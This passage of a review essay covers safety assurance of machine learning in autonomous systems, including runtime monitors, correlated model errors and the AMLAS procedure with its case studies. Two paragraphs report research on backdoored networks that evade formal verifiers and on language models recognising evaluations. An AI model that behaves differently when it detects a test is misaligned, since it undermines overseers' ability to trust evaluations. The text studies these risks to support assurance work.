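| Adaptable | MD06 monitoring and controlling diversity across a fleet |

Engineers can monitor the model's inputs, environment, internals and outputs. For the sign classifier, an input monitor could reject images that are almost black, and an environment monitor could check that the car is still in the UK. An internal monitor can detect when radiation has changed the computer's memory. An output monitor checks whether the model's answers are plausible.

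Engineers also need to know how long the model takes to respond. This is relatively easy to work out for most neural networks, which do about the same amount of calculation for every input. To support accident investigations, the system should at least record the model's inputs, along with its internal state if that changes over time. In 2019 it was unclear how often to record and how long to keep the data (MD02).

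### Why a model may behave differently in use

Verification results are only useful if they represent how the model will behave in service. The survey gives four reasons why the inputs may differ:

- The training and verification data did not represent the operational domain, or people started using the system more widely than its designers intended.
- A component that supplies the model's inputs has failed.
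- An attacker is manipulating the inputs.
- The world has changed, perhaps because people have adapted to the model's own behaviour.

The resulting mismatch is called distribution shift. Most methods for detecting it need many inputs, which may take too long to collect. If a detector needs 1,000 images and the camera supplies ten per second, a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 kilometres before the detector can respond. Checking whether each input falls in a box of the input space that contains no training data is faster, but works poorly for images (MD01).

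A model can also change when it moves to different hardware, because computers can round numbers differently. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, while in double precision it is 1. The order of operations can also affect the result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with backdoors that respond to details such as the precision or order of operations on the computer they run on. Such a network can behave correctly in its exact mathematical form, which is what verification tools analyse, but swap its labels once deployed. All the verifiers they tested missed this. The survey's advice to use the same numerical precision in training and operation, and to test on the final hardware, therefore still applies to a model with a formal proof.

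A large language model may recognise that it is being tested, a problem the survey did not foresee. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) state in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often do this, and that test results lose their validity if the models then behave differently. Their benchmark contains transcripts of real use and of tests from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. It measures how well models tell the two apart and how recognisable each test is.

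Developers have seen signs of this since at least 2024. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites an Anthropic report from that year in which Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned, during an information-retrieval task, that it might be in a test. It also cites later work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment and often identified their exact purpose.

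A model that can recognise a test might behave differently in it, though recognising the test does not prove that it does. An assessor therefore cannot assume that good behaviour in a test will continue in use, and keeping the verification set from the developers does not help if the model can recognise it. The safety case needs further evidence, for example that the model cannot distinguish those particular tests from real use. This is a much smaller concern for a sign classifier, unless somebody has planted a backdoor like those of Szász and colleagues.

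### Living with wrong outputs

To tolerate a wrong output, the system has to detect it and then replace it with something usable. A measure of the model's confidence could help, but the survey found none that is generally suitable (MD03). It describes three architectures that do not depend on one.

In the monitor architecture, simple software checks each output and has the model try again if the answer is unacceptable, such as a limit of 70 mph on a residential street. A monitor that accepted only the limits on the car's map would be safer in some ways, but the car could then never respond to a temporary sign at roadworks, which is one reason to have a sign classifier (MD04).

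In the switch architecture, the system replaces an invalid output with the output of conventional software, a fixed safe value or the model's last good output. The replacement can also be dangerous. For example, a car that has just left a motorway may reuse the motorway's 70 mph speed limit. A human can serve as the monitor or the fallback, as when a self-driving car hands control to its driver.

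The aggregator architecture combines the outputs of several models, in the hope that they will not all be wrong together. Suppose two models distinguish 30 mph signs from 50 mph signs, and each misreads 1% of them. The system slows down if the models disagree, so the dangerous case is when both misread the same sign and agree on the wrong answer. If their errors are independent, this happens on 0.01 × 0.01 of signs, or 100 in a million.

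If the errors have correlation ρ, the joint failure rate is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the error rate of each model:

| Correlation between errors | Signs per million that both models get wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1,090 |
| 0.5 | 5,050 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

With a correlation of 0.5, adding the second model only halves the number of undetected errors, whereas independence would cut it by 99%. Models trained on the same photographs could easily have correlated errors. If none of the photographs show snow on the signs, both models may fail on the same snow-covered signs. The survey left open how independent such models can be (MD05).

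Recent evidence suggests that language models may be poor backups for each other because their errors are correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. More accurate models may therefore make worse backups for each other.

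These figures do not settle MD05, because neither work trained several models on one fixed data set, and a correlation between the sizes of forecasting errors cannot be used directly in the formula for two sign classifiers. Still, the figures make independence a poor default assumption. Developers who rely on an aggregator should measure how often their models fail together, especially in rare conditions.

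### Updates and fleets

Engineers can update the machine learning model in a car while the car is in a safe state, such as parked and empty with the brake on and the doors locked. A system that cannot stop can run two copies of the model and update the backup before switching to it. Some software platforms let engineers replace code while it runs. In each case, the system has to reject updates that are corrupted, incomplete, incompatible or malicious.

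A manufacturer with thousands of cars may release an update gradually and watch its effects, though this raises the ethical question of who receives the untried version first. If every car runs the same model, one fault can affect them all at once, but running many versions gives the manufacturer more models to assure. The survey found little guidance on managing this diversity (MD06), and only two of its 12 deployment methods supported updating. Ashmore and colleagues suggested this was because few manufacturers, if any, had a large fleet of autonomous systems in use in 2019.

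## How the survey became AMLAS, and how AMLAS has fared

Ashmore and colleagues gave developers properties to aim for, called desiderata, and methods for achieving them, but no way to assemble the evidence into a safety case. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) turned the desiderata into argument patterns, which are reusable templates for parts of a safety case, with blanks for the details of a particular system. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* in February 2021, three months before the survey appeared in its journal. AMLAS sets out six stages of work that produce the evidence for such templates. Paterson and Calinescu co-wrote all three works, and Ashmore commented on a draft of AMLAS. In a later journal account,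 *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write that the survey "provided the initial basis for the development of AMLAS".

### From properties to claims

In the general template of Picardi and colleagues, developers claim that certain activities give a data set or a model a desired property. Suppose small scratches on a camera lens should not affect a classifier much. The developers make this precise by requiring at least 98% accuracy with a scratch of up to 1 mm. As evidence, they add synthetic scratches to the training images and test the model on photographs taken through lenses scratched in a laboratory. An assessor can question each step, for example by asking whether lenses in service get scratches longer than 1 mm.

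Picardi and colleagues added one requirements stage before the survey's lifecycle, and AMLAS has two such stages. In the first, safety scoping, engineers use the hazards of the whole system to work out what the component must do, in terms that would apply to any technology. In the second, they translate this into measurable requirements for a learnt model. The survey's four stages follow. Each of the six stages ends with a completed argument pattern, a diagram that breaks claims into smaller claims until each one is supported directly by evidence.

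AMLAS kept all four data desiderata, and developers must now argue for each one with its own validation results. Of the survey's model properties, Hawkins and colleagues always call for safety requirements covering performance and robustness, but they include interpretability only where developers can link it to a safety outcome. Picardi and colleagues had already left reusability out of the properties most relevant to safety. By 2025, interpretability and reusability had become practical considerations that may influence the design as long as they do not compromise the safety requirements.

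This is sensible for reusability, since a model can be safe in one car without suiting any other. Demoting interpretability has a greater downside, because an assessor who cannot understand a model has to rely almost entirely on tests.

### A stop sign, from hazard to evidence

Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with a hypothetical component that finds stop signs in a self-driving car's video. If it misses one, the car may drive straight into a junction. Engineers first decide how many missed signs would be acceptable per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful and competent driver, and then estimate how many signs the car will meet. If the limit were one missed sign in 100,000 miles and the car met 100 signs every 1,000 miles, it could miss at most one sign in 10,000.

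The camera photographs each sign many times as the car approaches, so Paterson and colleagues write the requirements for single frames:

- The component must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres.
- The probability of detecting a stop sign that does not exist must be below 1% in each frame, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.
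- The detected position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

In the second stage, these become a single requirement that the detector's mean average precision be at least 0.90. Average precision for one type of sign is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of signs found) as the detection threshold changes. A detection counts as correct only if the box the model draws overlaps the true box enough.

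The new requirement is weaker than the ones it replaces. A detector that finds 90% of the signs without a false alarm, and never finds the rest, scores exactly 0.90. But it misses 10% of the signs in the test frames, while the first safety requirement allows only 5%. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show that the threshold satisfies all three safety requirements. For position, however, they suggest showing that boxes poor enough to violate the precision limit also violate the 1.2-metre limit. The safety case needs the reverse, that a detector with unacceptable position errors cannot reach 0.90.

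The detector must also reach 0.90 across a range of conditions. Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. To meet their completeness requirement, the developers need samples of every viable combination. If they took ten photographs of each, they could need up to 17,280 photographs of stop signs alone.

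The hypothetical data come from Germany, so the team checks the images and removes signs that do not apply in the UK. It has too few pictures of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. For balance, the team wants equal numbers of images of every sign in the Highway Code. Warnings about particular kinds of wildlife are rare, so it merges them into one class, which evens out the totals without adding photographs.

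The team verifies the model in fog with DeepCert, a tool that varies the amount of fog in an image instead of changing pixels arbitrarily. This partly answers the survey's objection that mathematical distances mean little on the road. In an illustrative graph, the detector's precision falls below 0.90 once the fog level passes 0.5. If the car will never drive in thicker fog, the team can argue that the model is robust enough, but somebody still has to establish what a fog level of 0.5 looks like on a real road. The car's computer needs a lighter version of the model with less precise weights, so the team repeats the verification on that hardware.

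### What a per-frame limit permits

At an assumed 30 frames a second, a false-detection rate of 1% per frame allows an average of 18 false stop signs a minute, or 1,080 an hour. The car must therefore combine results from several frames before it acts. Hawkins and colleagues give an example in which a car registers a pedestrian only if the detector finds one in most of a series of frames.

Suppose the car takes five frames at a time and reports a stop sign if at least three of them show one. If errors in different frames are independent, the car reports a false sign about once in 100,000 groups. With 21,600 groups an hour, that is roughly one false sign every five hours. But an advertisement that looks like a stop sign will probably still look like one a thirtieth of a second later. If the detector makes the same mistake in all five frames, voting doesn't help, and the car reports 216 false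 signs an hour.

Missed signs raise the same problem. One detector might detect each sign in 95% of the frames that show it, which gives the car plenty of chances to stop. Another might detect 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and always miss the twentieth, perhaps because snow covers it. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, both detectors meet the 95% requirement, but the second misses 500 times as many signs as the limit of one in 10,000 allows. The safety case therefore also needs a requirement on how misses cluster.

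### An independent test: braking for pedestrians

Markus Borg and colleagues from Swedish research and industry tried AMLAS on SMIRK, a working emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Their paper, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), describes what they believe to be the first comprehensive use of AMLAS independent of its authors, although those authors gave the team a workshop. SMIRK operates on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

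When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" is then meant to reject objects unlike those in the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. The cage uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data.

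Borg and colleagues organised their 20 data requirements under the survey's four desiderata, adapting many of them from an earlier pedestrian-detection example that York researchers had helped write. An independent team tested the model on 208,884 images of people and objects that the developers had not used:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per 100 images, within 80 m | at least 93 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
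| Missed pedestrians per 100 images, within 50 m | at most 7 | 0.18 | 3.2 |
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK fails one of its requirements as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets them all. The requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of five-frame sequences, but they apply a limit of 3% in the results, and SMIRK's rate is 2.3%. The project produced all 34 of the documents and other items that AMLAS prescribes, including the record of a formal inspection of the requirements, but the 2022 text still contains the discrepancy.

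Within 80 metres, the cage cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 210 to 2,972. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were images of the same figure, a male construction worker. The training data contained only people in casual or business clothes, so the cage probably rejected him because he looked unlike them. Road workers are among the people a car is most likely to meet, and the overall miss rate does not show this failure.

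SMIRK also provides measured data on how misses cluster. In an earlier test by the developers, the detector alone missed 0.17% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.003% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more. The actual figure was 0.21%, roughly 70 times as high.

In 25 simulated trips towards a pedestrian, SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and SMIRK barely slowed down. It never braked for a cone, a cube or any of the other shapes. The simulator contains only what the developers put in it, so these shapes were nearly all SMIRK had to reject. Borg and colleagues call this an important limit on their data.

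### Wildfires, sepsis and prostate cancer

According to Paterson and colleagues, a 2023 project applied AMLAS in full to a satellite system that detects wildfires and sends alerts. The project's safety argument centres on two hazards: missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. Two of the project's four authors had written AMLAS, so the project is better evidence that people can complete the procedure than that it works well for those who didn't write it.

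The AI Clinician is a harder case because it uses reinforcement learning. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, split into four-hour blocks. The original model received a reward when patients survived for 90 days.

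Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and medical literature to define four kinds of unsafe decision. One was to give no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. They retrained the model with a penalty for these decisions. Clinicians had made them in 2.2% of 984,269 recorded data points. The original model chose them in 2.0% and the retrained one in 1.9%, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

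It is hard to tell how much this improves safety. By the definition above, clinicians acted unsafely in 53.7% of the cases where a patient had low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues suggest that some doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, the definition is too broad, and part of the improvement is only closer agreement with it. The project used old records, did not estimate how patients would have fared, and left out AMLAS's work on data management and deployment testing. Two of its six authors had also written AMLAS.

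Paterson and colleagues also describe a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer and has reached clinical use. Deployment revealed hazards that nobody had identified during design. In one, the system correctly reports cancer but marks too little of the affected tissue, an error that a test counting only correct diagnoses would miss. The team therefore returned to its original hazard analysis, which belongs to the first stage of AMLAS.

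### Uptake

York offers less evidence of official uptake of AMLAS than of its applications. Paterson and colleagues say AMLAS has "supported" guidance in three sectors and point to three documents. The strongest example is the supplementary guidance on AMLAS for healthcare from the NHS in England. The others are an introductory book on AI assurance from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Ashmore's employer, and ISO/PAS 8800, an international document on AI safety in road vehicles. "Supported" could mean that these bodies adopted parts of the procedure or only that they cited it, and Paterson and colleagues do not claim that any of them requires it. Staff from the defence laboratory and NHS Digital had also reviewed the first draft of AMLAS, so their organisations already knew of it.

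How much companies use AMLAS is harder to judge. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, and had to obscure who had contributed what. Other companies may be using AMLAS without publishing their safety cases.

### Limits and replies

Ashmore and colleagues left out the safety of the whole system, and AMLAS only partly closes this gap. It explicitly assumes that somebody else has correctly identified the system's safety requirements. In SMIRK's two collisions, the detector found the pedestrian immediately but the car did not have enough room to stop, so improving the detector would not have helped.

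York responded in 2022 with a companion guide, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (SACE), which covers the wider system. Paterson and colleagues say developers must combine AMLAS with SACE or an industry standard such as ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise in road vehicles even when nothing has broken. Borg and colleagues combined AMLAS with ISO 21448 and found the two compatible.

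AMLAS also covers only part of machine learning. Hawkins and colleagues designed it mainly for supervised models that finish learning before deployment, though they expected its advice on requirements and data to help with reinforcement learning too. The sepsis project supports that expectation for requirements. The 2025 account sets large language models aside in a footnote and lists reinforcement learning, unsupervised learning and continuous assurance during operation as future work. AMLAS would be an awkward fit for a language model because its data requirements depend on the component having a defined task and an operating environment that can be described.

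Neither Borg and colleagues nor Festor and colleagues compared a system developed with AMLAS to one developed without it, so their studies don't show whether the procedure makes systems safer. York is running further case studies, but Paterson and colleagues expect them to give qualitative insights into whether the procedure is feasible and produces a clear safety case.

They also concede that nobody has settled how to justify the data desiderata on safety grounds. The AMLAS template for data has a space where developers must explain why relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance are the right kinds of requirement. The stop-sign team would struggle to fill it in. It can show that it has equal numbers of each class of sign, but not why safety requires as many wildlife warnings as stop signs, when missing a stop sign is much more dangerous.
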